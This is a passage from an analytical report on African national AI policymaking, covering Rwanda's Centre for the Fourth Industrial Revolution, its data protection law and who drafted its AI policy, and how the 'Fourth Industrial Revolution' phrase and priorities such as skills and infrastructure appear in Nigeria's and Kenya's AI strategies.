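On paper, the centre belongs more to the government than to the Forum. The Forum's profile, *C4IR Rwanda*, describes a collaboration between the two and names the ICT ministry as the host institution, while the OECD's entry lists only the ministry as the responsible organisation. Neither gives a core budget, so it is hard to tell who pays the running costs. The best-documented funding comes from the Gates Foundation, which in November 2025 committed $7,374,838 over 34 months to the centre's AI Scaling Hub, a programme to spread AI tools in health, farming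 and education (*Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, 2025).

### The data protection law

Rwanda's law on personal data and privacy dates from 13 October 2021, according to the OECD's *AI initiatives from Rwanda*. It requires organisations to handle personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and for a limited purpose. Unlike the AI policy, it binds companies, including any that train AI on Rwandan medical records.

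Later accounts gave the centre a larger part in the law. The article from before the launch says the centre "had a role" in the drafting. The World Economic Forum's *Rwanda Launches Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution, Joins Global Network* (2022), from the day of the launch, says it played "a leading role". The Forum's later article, *Rwanda's AI strategy*, calls the centre "instrumental". All three accounts come from the centre or its two parent organisations, and none identifies a clause that the centre wrote. The centre very probably took part, but how much it changed the law is unknown.

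Ndayishimiye said the centre wanted the law to protect privacy and also to attract companies that work with data. If a company like Facebook made money by improving its face-detection software in Rwanda, he argued, "we should be able to benefit from that". This is a bargaining position towards foreign technology companies, and it fits poorly with the idea that the centre simply represented their interests.

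### Who wrote the AI policy?

The ICT ministry requested the policy in the first quarter of 2020, the same quarter as the Davos agreement. Drafting began in July 2020, consultations ran until June 2021, and a full draft existed by July 2021, eight months before the centre's official launch. Ministries and others reviewed the text in 2022, and Cabinet approved it in April 2023. The dates for the policy come from a guide to AI policymaking by GIZ (2025), the German government's development agency.

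The participants disagree about who led the policy's development and who supported it. In *The National AI Policy*, Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation names itself and the Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority (RURA) as the developers, with support from GIZ's FAIR Forward programme, C4IR Rwanda and The Future Society, a nonprofit that advises governments on AI. GIZ instead describes C4IR Rwanda as a joint leader with the ministry and RURA, and lists only itself and The Future Society as support. In UCD's *AI policies in Africa* (2025), the researcher Thompson Gyedu Kwarkye mentions the ministry, the Rwandan Space Agency, GIZ and The Future Society, but not C4IR Rwanda.

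The ministry commissioned the policy, and RURA developed the ethical guidelines that accompany it. The Future Society probably wrote much of the text. Its staff and a GIZ colleague presented the project at a 2020 session of the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting on internet policy. According to the session description (Internet Governance Forum, 2020), the ministry and RURA had engaged The Future Society for 2020 and 2021, with GIZ handling implementation.

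According to the same description, AI could "dramatically improve lives and livelihoods across Rwanda", but the opportunities were "inextricably connected with serious risks". The policy's executive summary opens with nearly the same two sentences. Another line from the description, about "rigorous planning and design" and ethical principles at every stage, reappeared in a 2023 New Times report on the views of Joris Cyizere, then the centre's acting managing director. The ministry or GIZ may have written the lines first, and an opening paragraph is a small part of a policy. Still, the match shows that language from the advisers' presentation reached the policy and the centre's public statements.

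The centre's own contribution to the drafting is less clear. The Forum claims that the centre combined "international insights" with Rwanda's needs, which is too general to show what it did. GIZ adds that the drafters consulted experts from the Forum and the OECD, so some of the Forum's advice may not have come through the centre. The evidence is firmer for the centre's work on a related tool, the AI Readiness and Maturity Framework of October 2022, which tracks the country's progress in areas such as skills and infrastructure. The ministry developed the framework with the centre and with GIZ's support, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

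### How the policy uses AI to serve Vision 2050

The ministry's published text is a summary of a longer policy. Apart from the centre's name, the summary's closest wording to "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is in an objective to create a trusted data ecosystem "as an Enabler of the AI Revolution". The African Union used similar wording a year later.

The ministry ties AI to Vision 2050, Rwanda's long-term plan for becoming a knowledge-based economy. It calls AI "a momentous opportunity" to achieve the plan's objectives and describes Rwanda's role in the region as "Africa's AI Lab and Responsible AI Champion". It also describes data as "the energy that will fuel Rwanda as Africa's AI Hub". The policy's plans for making Rwanda a hub include a feasibility study for a continental AI hub, land for data centres, a special visa for exceptional talent and easier rules for foreign students who want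 to stay.

The ministry says much less about being late than South Africa's commission did. It wants a workforce that can "remain competitive", but it does not mention missed industrial revolutions. The Future Society had been more anxious in 2020, when it argued that the pace of the digital revolution meant developing areas "cannot afford to lag behind". As an adviser, it therefore brought something close to the 4IR framing into the process, but the ministry's summary put more emphasis on opportunity than on the fear of falling behind.

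The policy has six priority areas, 14 main recommendations and a plan covering the five financial years from 2023/24.

| Priority area | Example of planned work | Usual lead |
|---|---|---|
| Skills and AI literacy | AI lessons in the school curriculum | Education ministry |
| Infrastructure and computing | A roadmap for a data centre serving the continent | Information society authority |
| Data | Rules for sharing data between public and private bodies | C4IR Rwanda and the ICT ministry |
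| Use of AI in the public sector | Guidelines for buying AI | ICT ministry and other agencies |
| Use of AI in the private sector | Prototypes for five national AI projects | C4IR Rwanda and the ICT ministry |
| Ethical guidelines | A revised version every three years | RURA |

The ministry calls the first three areas "enablers" and the next two "accelerators", which leaves ethics as the only "safeguard". In an allAfrica opinion piece, *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026), Moses Mugisha wrote that roughly 70% of the policy is devoted to skills. He argued that this emphasis was deliberate, because regulators have to understand AI before they can write rules for it. His reasoning is sensible, but the figure looks high. Only 21 of the 73 numbered activities come under the skills heading, though training also appears under others.

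The centre's stated purpose is to test rules, but the plan gives it a large role in AI adoption. It leads or shares six of the seven data tasks and all six tasks in the first private-sector group, which includes demonstrations to show companies the benefits of AI. It leads no tasks on skills or infrastructure, and most of the ethics work belongs to RURA.

The policy was short of money from the beginning. After Cabinet approved it, The New Times reported that it would cost $76.5 million over five years, of which at least $1.2 million was already funded. The Gates Foundation's later grant to the centre is about six times that $1.2 million.

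### Kagame's "equalizing force"

When President Paul Kagame opened the centre, he said he hoped it would make the Fourth Industrial Revolution "an equalizing force". He seems to have meant equality between Africa and richer regions. In the same speech, he asked for partnerships that would build skills, close the financing gaps that stop African businesses from growing, and harmonise data rules across the continent, The New Times reported. At a United Nations-backed summit in Geneva in July 2026, he again argued that AI must benefit people across the world, including in Africa, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kagame Says Investing in Africa's AI Solutions a Win for Everyone* (2026). But the phrase could equally describe equality within Rwanda, such as between a clinic in Kigali and one in a village. Most of the centre's practical work concerns gaps within the country.

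Its best-known pilot was in health care. Babylon, which traded in Rwanda as Babyl, let people consult a doctor by mobile phone. It added an AI tool that suggested questions for its call-centre nurses to ask and helped them decide what care each patient needed. The pilot applied Chatbots RESET, a World Economic Forum framework for using chatbots responsibly in health care. Babyl was handling up to 4,000 consultations a day, but that figure doesn't measure whether patients did better. Babylon collapsed in 2023, so the pilot is poor evidence that such a service can last.

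The centre also worked with Insightiv, a start-up whose software reads medical scans. It helped the company validate the software with Rwanda's national health agency and design rules for sharing the data needed to do so. For a small local firm, access to hospital data may matter more than anything in a national strategy. At the launch, the centre planned similar help for 30 health start-ups through an agreement with the Novartis Foundation and Norrsken, which supports entrepreneurs.

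The centre's work has shifted from pilots towards wider use since 2025, when it also helped to host a continental AI summit in Kigali. In March of that year the government announced a plan for 50 AI applications in health, education, farming and public administration, according to Hanyurwimfura's *Advancing science through the development of artificial intelligence* (2026). The Scaling Hub works in several of the same fields, and the Gates Foundation's grant targets maternal health, farm productivity and learning. If the tools work, poorer Rwandans should gain from them. The centre has also advertised for a specialist to assess and audit the hub's AI systems. According to the job notice, C4IR Rwanda's *Lead, Data Governance & AI Safety*, the specialist reports to the hub's director, who is also responsible for getting the systems into use.

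It is still unclear whether any of this has made Rwanda or Africa more equal. *Assessing Rwanda's Potential in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Innovation*, a policy brief from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), credits the centre with "an increasingly influential role". It also finds that women and rural people have less access to technology, that many people cannot afford devices or data, and that start-ups depend on expensive foreign cloud services because the country has few of the chips needed to train AI. UNDP's criticisms carry more weight than its praise because it was due to sign a partnership with the centre at the launch, to shape "Africa's 4IR agenda".

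### Expertise or an outside agenda?

Rwanda needed help with the policy. Hanyurwimfura, who runs an internet of things research centre at the University of Rwanda, reports the country still has too few AI researchers and engineers. Its partners contributed a review of other countries' policies and a method for consulting more than 120 people. The resulting plan has indicators, budgets and a named lead for each task, which is more than many strategies offer. Rwanda ranked third in Africa in the 2023 Government AI Readiness Index, partly because it adopted a policy early, according to Hanyurwimfura.

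Kwarkye doubts that foreigners were in charge. He finds that Rwanda takes a "defensive" stance towards global technology powers, works with partners that let it follow its own policy, and ties control of data to national security because of its history of identity-based violence. He considers Ghana more accommodating. Public bodies checked the text at six of the eight drafting workshops, which gives his view some support.

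Angella Ndaka takes the opposite view. In *AI – Ready?* (2024), she compared the strategies of Rwanda, Egypt and Mauritius and found all three organised around economic growth, innovation and ethics, with much the same content as global discussions of AI. She calls Rwanda's policy the product of "a colonized autocracy", in which the government dominates and the people are "almost invisible". The published plan supports her point about the public. Although it proposes an awareness campaign and a yearly consultation forum, the leading bodies it names include government agencies, the centre and business associations, but no patient, consumer or workers' group.

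Her argument about foreign control is weaker. She takes the policy's omission of technology companies as a sign of "who may actually be invisibly driving" it, but the omission is just as consistent with companies having had little to do with it. She also lists the government's role in controlling technological dominance from outside as the policy's distinctive feature, which is close to Kwarkye's reading.

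The case for an outside agenda is stronger when it rests on how the strategies were funded and drafted. GIZ and The Future Society also supported Ghana's draft strategy, and the Ghanaian and Rwandan teams held a joint workshop in February 2022, so some of the resemblance between African strategies may come from shared advisers. Because so little of Rwanda's plan was funded when it was approved, donors could also influence which parts went ahead. Hanyurwimfura observes that international collaborations tend to be tied to individual projects and to have short-lived effects. The Forum also had its own reason to be in Kigali, because it wanted to spread the rules tested by the centre to other countries through its network.

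The partners seem to have had more influence on how Rwanda wrote and financed its policy than on what it wanted. The government chose the centre's subjects and based the policy on its own development plan, and being a test site suited it as well as the Forum. However, no published record shows what the partners proposed and the ministry refused. Such a record would be better evidence of their influence than the finished policy.

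On 8 June 2026 Cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency to coordinate the development and adoption of AI, a job the 2023 policy had intended for a Responsible AI Office inside the ministry. In October Kagame appointed Olivier Twagirayezu, who had directed the centre's Scaling Hub since 2025, as the agency's chief operations officer, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: National Ai Agency Gets New Leaders* (2026).

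## How did the phrase enter the Nigerian and Kenyan strategies?

The phrase entered the Nigerian and Kenyan AI strategies without the backing of an institution like South Africa's commission or Rwanda's centre. Communications ministries led the work in both countries. The *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024) by Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy, which the government released as a draft in August 2024, calls AI "the driving force behind the Fourth Industrial Revolution". The *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), which Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy published seven months later, places AI "at the forefront of the Fourth Industrial Revolution".

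Neither ministry gave a source for its sentence, but the phrase was already familiar. Nigerian officials had used it in speeches since at least 2019, and Kenya's government had been studying AI alongside other new technologies since 2018. The position of each sentence shows why the drafters used the phrase, and the lists of contributors and funders show who could have added it.

### Nigeria before the AI strategy

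Ogbonnaya Onu, then Nigeria's science minister, was an early user of the phrase. At a digital economy summit in November 2019, he urged the country to take full advantage of the Fourth Industrial Revolution (CNBC Africa, *Nigeria cannot miss 4th Industrial Revolution, says Ogbonnaya Onu*, 2019). Later, at a workshop on a revised science and innovation policy for 2022, he argued that the revolution gave Nigeria a chance to catch up with the rest of the world, and that it need not worry about having missed the earlier ones (Tribune Online, *Fourth industrial revolution offer Nigeria to catch up on technology advancement*).

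Onu thought the missed industrial revolutions mattered little, while South Africa's commission drew a much gloomier lesson from them. Both still wanted their countries to join the fourth, so that conclusion evidently did not depend on how they read the history.

Other Nigerian public bodies also used the phrase. Umar Danbatta, as head of the telecoms regulator, said that Nigeria had the policies and rules to play a leading role in the 4IR. He cited the National Digital Economy Policy and Strategy, a ten-year plan running from 2020, according to Terraskills' *Nigeria is Policy ready for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*. The state-owned Bank of Industry, which lends to Nigerian businesses, uses the World Economic Forum's definition in *Fourth Industrial Revolution*. But it also calls the 4IR "the digital revolution", a name that better fits Schwab's third revolution, which brought computers.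 As in the African Union's digital strategy, officials used a familiar phrase without much concern for the theory behind it.

The digital economy policy is the first forerunner of the AI strategy. In the later draft, the communications ministry described AI as one of that policy's eight pillars. The second is the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR), which the government established in November 2020 under its information technology agency, NITDA. The centre works on AI, robotics, drones, connected devices and other emerging technologies. According to the OECD's *National Centre for AI and Robotics* (2025), it aims to promote research and practical applications in areas of national interest, and it has a digital fabrication laboratory.

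That is much the same set of technologies as Schwab's, apart from biotechnology. Nigeria therefore had a state centre for 4IR technologies in the same year that Rwanda agreed to host the Forum's centre. But Nigeria named its centre after two of the technologies, so it didn't have to keep using the phrase to match the centre's name.

### From a workshop to a published strategy

Nigeria's communications ministry, under the minister Bosun Tijani, included the AI strategy in a general work plan in October 2023. It presented the strategy as a way to improve Nigeria's "global readiness and adoption of AI". A white paper that year announced that the ministry would recruit leading AI researchers of Nigerian descent from around the world to help write it. Rwanda had brought in a foreign nonprofit, The Future Society, for much of the equivalent work, but Nigeria could draw on its large diaspora in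 universities and technology companies.

The main drafting event was a workshop from 15 to 18 April 2024. About 120 experts from Nigeria and its diaspora produced the first draft, according to a compilation marking the strategy's first two years (NCAIR, 2026). They met in plenary and in parallel groups on infrastructure, adoption, ethics, talent and other subjects. Tijani closed by thanking several state bodies, the training organisation Data Science Nigeria, and Microsoft, Google and Meta, according to Digital Times Nigeria.

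The August 2024 draft was visibly unfinished. The foreword page was blank, the implementation plan consisted of four headings, and the section on the fourth pillar, responsible AI, began by describing what "Pillar 3" would do. The draft probably had several authors and little final editing, so a single sentence in it is weak evidence of a settled government view.

The ministry then took public comments and held expert reviews and online sessions until January 2025, according to the OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026). The government launched the strategy in Lagos in April, Ozibo reported in *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity* (2025). By the time the ministry published the text in September, the strategy's five-year period had moved from 2024–2028 to 2025–2029.

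The strategy's formal status remained a little unclear after that. In March 2026, Tech Economy still called it "long-awaited" and expected final approval from the National Assembly (*Nigeria AI strategy*, 2026). *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026) treats it as adopted in September 2025 and describes it as non-binding. NCAIR dates the strategy from the workshop.

The 2025 version appears to follow the draft closely. It has the same five pillars, and references 30 to 72 in NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* are the same works in the same order as in the draft, with one addition at the end. Because references are numbered in the order the text cites them, the ministry probably did not rearrange the argument much.

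This doesn't settle whether the ministry kept the draft's sentence about the Fourth Industrial Revolution. The sentence had no citation, so the ministry could have cut it without changing the citation numbering. It is therefore safest to treat the sentence as evidence of the ministry's thinking in August 2024.

Tijani did not use the phrase in his message introducing NCAIR's compilation in April 2026. He wrote about productivity and President Bola Tinubu's aim of building a one-trillion-dollar economy.

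### What the phrase does in the Nigerian draft

The sentence comes in the second paragraph of the draft's introduction, under the heading "Imperatives for a National AI Strategy". The Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy then turned at once to the problems that AI creates for governments, including opaque algorithms, threats to privacy and lost jobs, rather than to the call for speed that a reader who knows the 4IR framing would expect. The ministry concluded that the government, as "the guardian of public welfare", must make sure the benefits reach everyone and should consult widely on how to do so.

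In this passage, the ministry uses the phrase to support a case for public responsibility, arguing that AI is important enough for the state to get involved. It could have made that point in other words. The phrase does not appear in the executive summary, the vision statement, the three broad objectives or the five pillars, where the ministry set out what it intended to do.

A few pages later, the ministry expressed the urgency of the 4IR framing without using the phrase, and in a stronger form than most texts that do use it. It called AI "a developmental equaliser", much as President Kagame had hoped that the 4IR would be an equalising force. But it added that AI would also divide countries. The leaders in applying it would "rule the emerging world", and a "perhaps impenetrable hierarchy" might leave others behind. For the first part of that warning, the ministry cited a 2024 World Economic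 Forum article on generative AI.

The ministry used international rankings to show that Nigeria was late, whereas South Africa's commission and Onu had counted missed revolutions. The rankings placed Nigeria 103rd of 193 countries for government readiness, 61st of 62 in the Global AI Index, and last of 25 in a scorecard from Tufts University. By April 2026, NCAIR could report a rise of 31 places in the government readiness ranking. Rankings are more useful to a minister than a history of industrial revolutions because they change within a term of office. They also encourage a government to work on whatever the ranking organisation chose to measure.

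The Forum's influence is easier to document in the draft's method than in its vocabulary. Five of the 72 references are Forum publications, and none is Schwab's book or essay. The ministry recommended the Forum's template for a "minimum viable" national AI strategy, in which a government assesses its priorities, strengths and weaknesses before committing scarce resources. It paired this with a similar guide from Boston Consulting Group and wrote that the two together gave countries a good starting point. The draft contains such an assessment of strengths and weaknesses, but this kind of analysis is standard in business planning, so the ministry could have produced it without the Forum's help.

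The draft also presents The Future Society as a model of how to consult. The ministry cited the organisation's support for three national AI strategies between 2020 and 2022, when the organisation was advising Rwanda.

### Who contributed to the Nigerian strategy?

The ministry's 2024 draft acknowledges Lagos Business School, Data Science Nigeria and three public bodies by name, and refers to everyone else as "other stakeholders". It contains figures "compiled by authors" but does not name them. In the 2025 version, NCAIR credits Tijani with the strategy's "conceptualisation" and Olubunmi Ajala, the centre's national director, with its "modelling", and lists 151 contributors with their organisations.

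About a third of the entries are from universities, in Nigeria and abroad. Large foreign technology companies account for roughly a seventh:

| Company | Entries on the list |
|---|---|
| Huawei | 7 |
| Meta | 5 |
| Microsoft | 5 |
| Amazon | 3 |
| Google | 2 |

The list also includes people from Nigerian start-ups, banks, news organisations and ministries, from two United Nations agencies, and from Luminate, a philanthropic foundation. It does not record what any of them contributed, so someone who attended all four days of the workshop would be listed in the same way as someone who commented on one page online.

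Joris Cyizere of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Rwanda is number 19 of about 150 contributors listed in the Nigerian strategy. He is the clearest personal link between the Forum's network and the strategy, but the link is weak because he was one of so many contributors and Nigerian ministers had been talking about the Fourth Industrial Revolution since before his centre existed. If he influenced the text, it was more likely through Rwanda's experience of writing an AI policy than by introducing the phrase.

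The companies had more people involved and a more obvious interest in the outcome. Google provides the best test because the Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy endorsed its report *AI Sprinters*, a plan for developing countries, in the draft. The ministry wrote that the report's considerations should "guide the Nigerian AI strategy". The first of the report's four recommendations is for governments to fully adopt "cloud-first policies", which means renting computing over the internet by default, a service Google sells.

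The company's advice got into the introduction, but the ministry contradicted part of it in the projects it listed under the infrastructure pillar. There it wanted national computing centres, a preference for hardware and software made in Nigeria, and less dependence on foreign technology. The strategy is closer to the company's recommendations on skills, data and supportive regulation, but these are common in national AI strategies and would probably have been there anyway.

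Data Science Nigeria may have mattered more than any single foreign company. It has nine entries on the list, including two for its founder, Olubayo Adekanmbi. According to NCAIR, it also delivers an AI training programme with money from Google's charitable arm. Adekanmbi and Ajala had leading roles in producing NCAIR's 2026 compilation, so they were describing their own work. The compilation does say that the strategy did not cause everything described in it.

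The draft names no funder. Luminate committed $1.5 million to the Nigeria AI Collective, a network that helps put the strategy into practice, but this does not show that Luminate paid for the drafting.

### Kenya's taskforce and digital plans

Kenya's first official work on AI began in 2018, when the ICT ministry appointed a taskforce on blockchain and AI. Blockchain is the shared digital ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin. Bitange Ndemo, formerly the ministry's most senior civil servant, chaired the group, which reported in 2019. Pairing the two technologies was natural at the time because governments were thinking about a revolution made up of many technologies.

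Two broader plans followed, the Digital Economy Blueprint and the National Digital Master Plan for 2022 to 2032. The blueprint mentioned AI as a tool for entrepreneurs. The master plan noted the importance of a national AI strategy and set out areas for it to address. In its AI strategy, the Kenyan ministry cites both plans as evidence of "political will". They do show that Kenya intended to write an AI strategy before 2025, when it thanked the donors who supported the work.

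### How Kenya wrote its strategy, and who paid

Kenya's process was longer than Nigeria's four-day workshop, and the *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* documents it in more detail. Researchers first reviewed other countries' strategies and mapped the people and organisations with a stake in AI. A large group then met for three workshops to agree on a vision, principles and topics, and elected a smaller working group, which met six times, twice online. The team also interviewed officials and development partners, held focus groups, ran town hall meetings in the counties and put a survey online.

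The team drew on all this to list strengths, limitations, opportunities and challenges, and based the proposed projects on that list. It presented the result at two further workshops, one for public bodies and one for people working in AI. The ministry reports that participants were "largely in agreement".

Timothy Waema, a professor at the University of Nairobi, was the lead consultant. Three of the other six technical experts came from the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international network that ran the project. The rest came from Kenyan research and technology organisations, including a law and technology centre at Strathmore University. Some of the text seems to predate William Kabogo's arrival as minister in January 2025. He signed the foreword, but the acknowledgments still thank the Cabinet Secretary for "her support".

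Foreign governments were much more visible than in Nigeria:

| Partner | Role in the Kenyan strategy |
|---|---|
| European Union | Paid for the strategy jointly with Germany |
| Germany's development ministry | Paid for the strategy jointly with the EU, through GIZ |
| Canada's International Development Research Centre | Thanked for its support |
| UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office | Thanked for its support |

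The ministry states that it alone is responsible for the contents and that they do not necessarily reflect the views of the EU or Germany. Such disclaimers are routine, and the membership lists are more informative. The working group, which discussed the substance, had 24 members, including four from GIZ, the funder's agency, three from the ICT ministry, two from the mobile operator Safaricom and one from Microsoft. The steering committee, which supervised the project, had seven members from the ministry and one from GIZ.

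GIZ is an unlikely source for the 4IR wording, though. It also supported Rwanda's policy, where the phrase appears only in the name of the Kigali centre. If GIZ advisers had spread the phrase from one strategy to the next, it should have appeared elsewhere in that policy too. The lists of Kenyan contributors include nobody from the World Economic Forum or its centres.

### Kenya's sentence and Schwab's

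The Kenyan sentence continues with a prediction that is close to one in Schwab's 2015 essay.

| | Schwab, 2015 | Kenya's strategy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What brings the change | A technological revolution | AI, the revolution's "key orchestrator" |
| What it will do | "fundamentally alter the way we live, work, and relate to one another" | "fundamentally reshape how we live, work, and interact" |

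The Kenyan version reads like a paraphrase. It uses the same adverb and lists the three activities in the same order, with "interact" in place of "relate to one another".

The similarity shows that Schwab's formula reached Kenya, but not that a drafter worked directly from his essay. The formula had circulated for almost ten years in speeches, consultants' reports and conference programmes, so a drafter could have picked it up without knowing its source. A chatbot could also have produced it, as could have happened with Schwab's line about blurred boundaries in South Africa's 2026 draft. The Kenyan ministry credits ChatGPT with more than a dozen of the strategy's illustrations, but that isn't evidence that it used ChatGPT for the text.

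"Fourth Industrial Revolution" had a narrower meaning in the Nigerian and Kenyan documents than in South Africa's, because they put AI at its centre. Schwab expected the transformation to come from many technologies combining, with AI as one of them. South Africa's commission was closer to his view in 2020, when it treated AI as one important technology among several. By 2024 the Nigerian ministry was calling AI the revolution's driving force. In the Kenyan version, AI brings about the transformation and organises the other technologies. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a plausible reason for the change, since it gave ministers a single product to think of when they heard about a technological revolution.

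### What the phrase does in the Kenyan strategy

The sentence in Kenya's strategy opens a short section called "Why AI", at the end of a chapter on AI and emerging technologies. The two sections before it define emerging technologies, with blockchain, connected devices, virtual reality and 3D printing as examples, and describe how AI makes them more useful. "Why AI" explains why the government wrote a strategy for AI alone. The ministry argues that AI drives the other technologies, and that a plan for data, skills, ethics and infrastructure built around AI can later serve the wider technology sector.

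The phrase was useful here in a small but real way. The 2018 taskforce had covered AI and blockchain together. Calling AI the leader of the Fourth Industrial Revolution let the ministry concentrate on AI without abandoning the older, wider agenda. The argument is also convenient because it presents the choice of AI as a fact about technology, when donors' interests and public excitement over chatbots may have influenced that choice just as much.

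Kenya's strategy, like Nigeria's, makes its appeal to hurry elsewhere and in different words. Kabogo's foreword describes an "urgent need" for Kenya to place itself "at the forefront of this technological revolution", but does not call it the fourth. The ministry also mentions a global AI race when it describes Kenyans' worries. The foreword and introduction do not mention industrial revolutions that Kenya missed.

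The four countries gave the phrase very different amounts of responsibility:

| Document | Where the phrase stands | What it does there |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa's commission report, 2020 | In the name of the commission | Defines the subject and the programme |
| Rwanda's AI policy, 2023 | In the name of the Kigali centre | Identifies a partner |
| Nigeria's draft strategy, 2024 | In the introduction | Shows that AI is important enough to need government attention |
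| Kenya's strategy, 2025 | In the section "Why AI" | Justifies a focus on AI over other new technologies |

The sentences that use the phrase in the Nigerian draft and the Kenyan strategy don't allocate money or assign tasks. An editor could replace "Fourth Industrial Revolution" with "current wave of technological change" in either document, and the surrounding paragraph would still make sense. In South Africa, the phrase's meaning might have affected funding, because the commission planned to tie training funds to the 4IR label and somebody would have had to decide which courses qualified.

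Kenya's plans for legislation refer to the wider group of technologies as "emerging technologies" rather than the "Fourth Industrial Revolution". The *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* proposes an "AI and Other Emerging Technologies Act" once AI has matured in the country. Buza and Taha report that a separate AI and Emerging Technologies Policy was still a draft open for public consultation in July 2026.

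## Which priorities did the strategies put first?

The four governments put economic growth and competitiveness at or near the top of their plans, to be pursued mainly through skills and digital infrastructure. Governance usually came later, though two of Nigeria's five pillars covered ethics and governance. The references to the Fourth Industrial Revolution in the Nigerian and Kenyan documents are not tied to any tasks, so the goals and projects are a better guide to what the ministries wanted. Some also include numbers, which makes them easier to test. The most ambitious of these is Nigeria's aim to give AI-related skills to 70% of its young workforce, which would mean training several million people a year.

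### Four sets of goals

The comparison below uses the 2020 report of the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution for South Africa, because the minister withdrew the 2026 draft policy. The Nigeria column uses the communications ministry's August 2024 draft. The Rwanda column uses the summary published by the country's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, and the Kenya column uses the *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030*.

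| | South Africa, 2020 | Rwanda, 2023 | Nigeria, 2024 | Kenya, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-listed objective | "economic competitiveness and societal wellbeing" | "Africa's AI Lab and Responsible AI Champion" | "Economic Growth and Competitiveness" | Modern digital infrastructure |
| Skills | First of eight recommendations | First of six priority areas, with no number to reach | 70% of the workforce aged 16 to 35 | AI lessons at all levels of school, with no number to reach |
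| Infrastructure | Networks and computing, planned with power, water and roads | A blueprint for a data centre serving the continent | National supercomputing centres that draw less than half their power from the grid | Three AI data centres and a chip factory within five years |
| Investment | Subsidies, tax breaks and state purchasing | A fund to invest in start-ups alongside private investors | Tax breaks and a research fund | An innovation fund and special economic zones |
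| Governance | A review of laws, seventh of eight recommendations | Ethical guidelines, last of six priority areas | Two of five pillars | One of four enablers |

The order of a list is weak evidence of what a government cares about. Kenya's ministry put a "robust governance framework" first in its opening summary of objectives, but began its detailed goals with infrastructure. It also grouped its themes into three pillars (infrastructure, data, and research and innovation) and four enablers (governance, talent, investment, and ethics and inclusion). Governance therefore has the same rank as talent, which the ministry clearly considers essential.

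Kenya's targets and deadlines show its priorities more clearly. The ministry wants the data centres and the chip factory within five years, cloud credits and other resources for 500 start-ups, and training for at least 1,000 potential investors in how to judge an AI company. Under governance and ethics, it lists things to count, such as policies adopted and the share of women working in AI, but sets no targets or deadlines, so an official could fall behind on safety standards without missing a target.

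Nigeria's two pillars give governance more room than any of the other documents do. The ministry proposed an expert group on ethics, an independent regulatory body and a framework for managing risk. It argued for them partly on commercial grounds, warning that biased systems would make people distrust AI and so slow its adoption. Ethical concerns are the only item rated "extreme" in the Nigerian draft's table of risks to the strategy, and the ministry described that risk as public distrust, not as harm to the people whom a faulty system misjudges. Rwanda's ministry also linked stronger regulation to public "confidence and acceptance". A ministry that justifies rules in this way may lose interest in them if people adopt AI without much trust.

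### From a revolution to a training course

The documents share an argument for these priorities, although none sets it out in full. It starts from the assumption that the change will happen anyway. When William Kabogo, Kenya's ICT minister, launched his country's strategy, he said the question was "not whether we shall adopt AI but how we will shape it", according to The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*. On this view, a government cannot usefully refuse AI and can only decide how early and how well to adopt it.

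The next step in the argument is that countries are rivals. Nigeria's ministry predicted that countries with a compelling AI strategy "will soar above others". South Africa's commission thought that failing to respond would threaten the country's industries and its people's ability "to participate in the world as equals". If the countries that move early gain most, a government should work on the obstacles it can remove soon. It cannot create a world-class AI company by decree, but it can pay for courses, cut taxes and issue visas. The commission accordingly called human capital "our biggest constraint in terms of economic competitiveness".

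The argument is weakest on going first. Nigeria's ministry compared AI with the mobile phones that spread across sub-Saharan Africa in the late 2000s, but phones were a success for late adopters, who bought a technology that companies elsewhere had already developed and made cheap. Moving early helps a country that wants to sell AI, since customers and skilled workers tend to stay where an industry began. A country that mainly wants better clinics and crop advice may lose little by waiting for a tested product. All four governments wanted to be regional leaders or producers as well as users, which is why moving early mattered so much to them.

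Training also helps a country compete only if the trained people work there, or at least for it. The ministries have not settled on a view of emigration. Nigeria's strategy lists brain drain as a threat, but describes the state's main training programme as a way to become a net exporter of technology talent. Rwanda's uses the number of Rwandan-trained AI professionals who go to work elsewhere, in person or remotely, as an indicator of success. Kenya's identifies the loss of specialists as a risk and includes plans to recruit foreign ones. Exporting skills can be sensible, because emigrants send money home and remote workers bring in foreign currency, but it is a different policy from building an AI industry.

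The documents also raise the prospect of job losses, while their plans assume that people with the right skills will find jobs. Kenya's ministry puts labour disruption first among citizens' concerns about AI and growth first among the benefits it promises, with a short assurance that it will address lost jobs "proactively". Nigeria's ministry is more specific, suggesting tailored unemployment benefits, job sharing and shorter working hours as well as retraining. South Africa's commission goes furthest, at least in theory, by asking whether people ought to work at all once income depends less on work.

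### What Nigeria's 70% target would take

Nigeria's ministry wrote that the country "aims to reduce unemployment by five percentage points" by giving AI-related skills and knowledge to at least 70% of its workforce aged 16 to 35. It set no deadline, gave no starting rate of unemployment and did not define the skills. Any estimate of the effort therefore needs assumptions, and these are as follows:

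- Nigeria has 200 million people. The ministry wrote "over 200 million", so this is on the low side.
- People aged 16 to 35 make up 33% of them, or 66 million. The ministry reported that 42% of Nigerians are under 15 and about 70% are under 30, which leaves 28% aged 15 to 29. Taking off 2% for the 15-year-olds and adding 7% for those aged 30 to 35 gives 33%.
- The work takes five years, the period that the draft strategy covered.
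- Nobody has the skills at the start, everyone needs only one course, and the size of the group stays the same.

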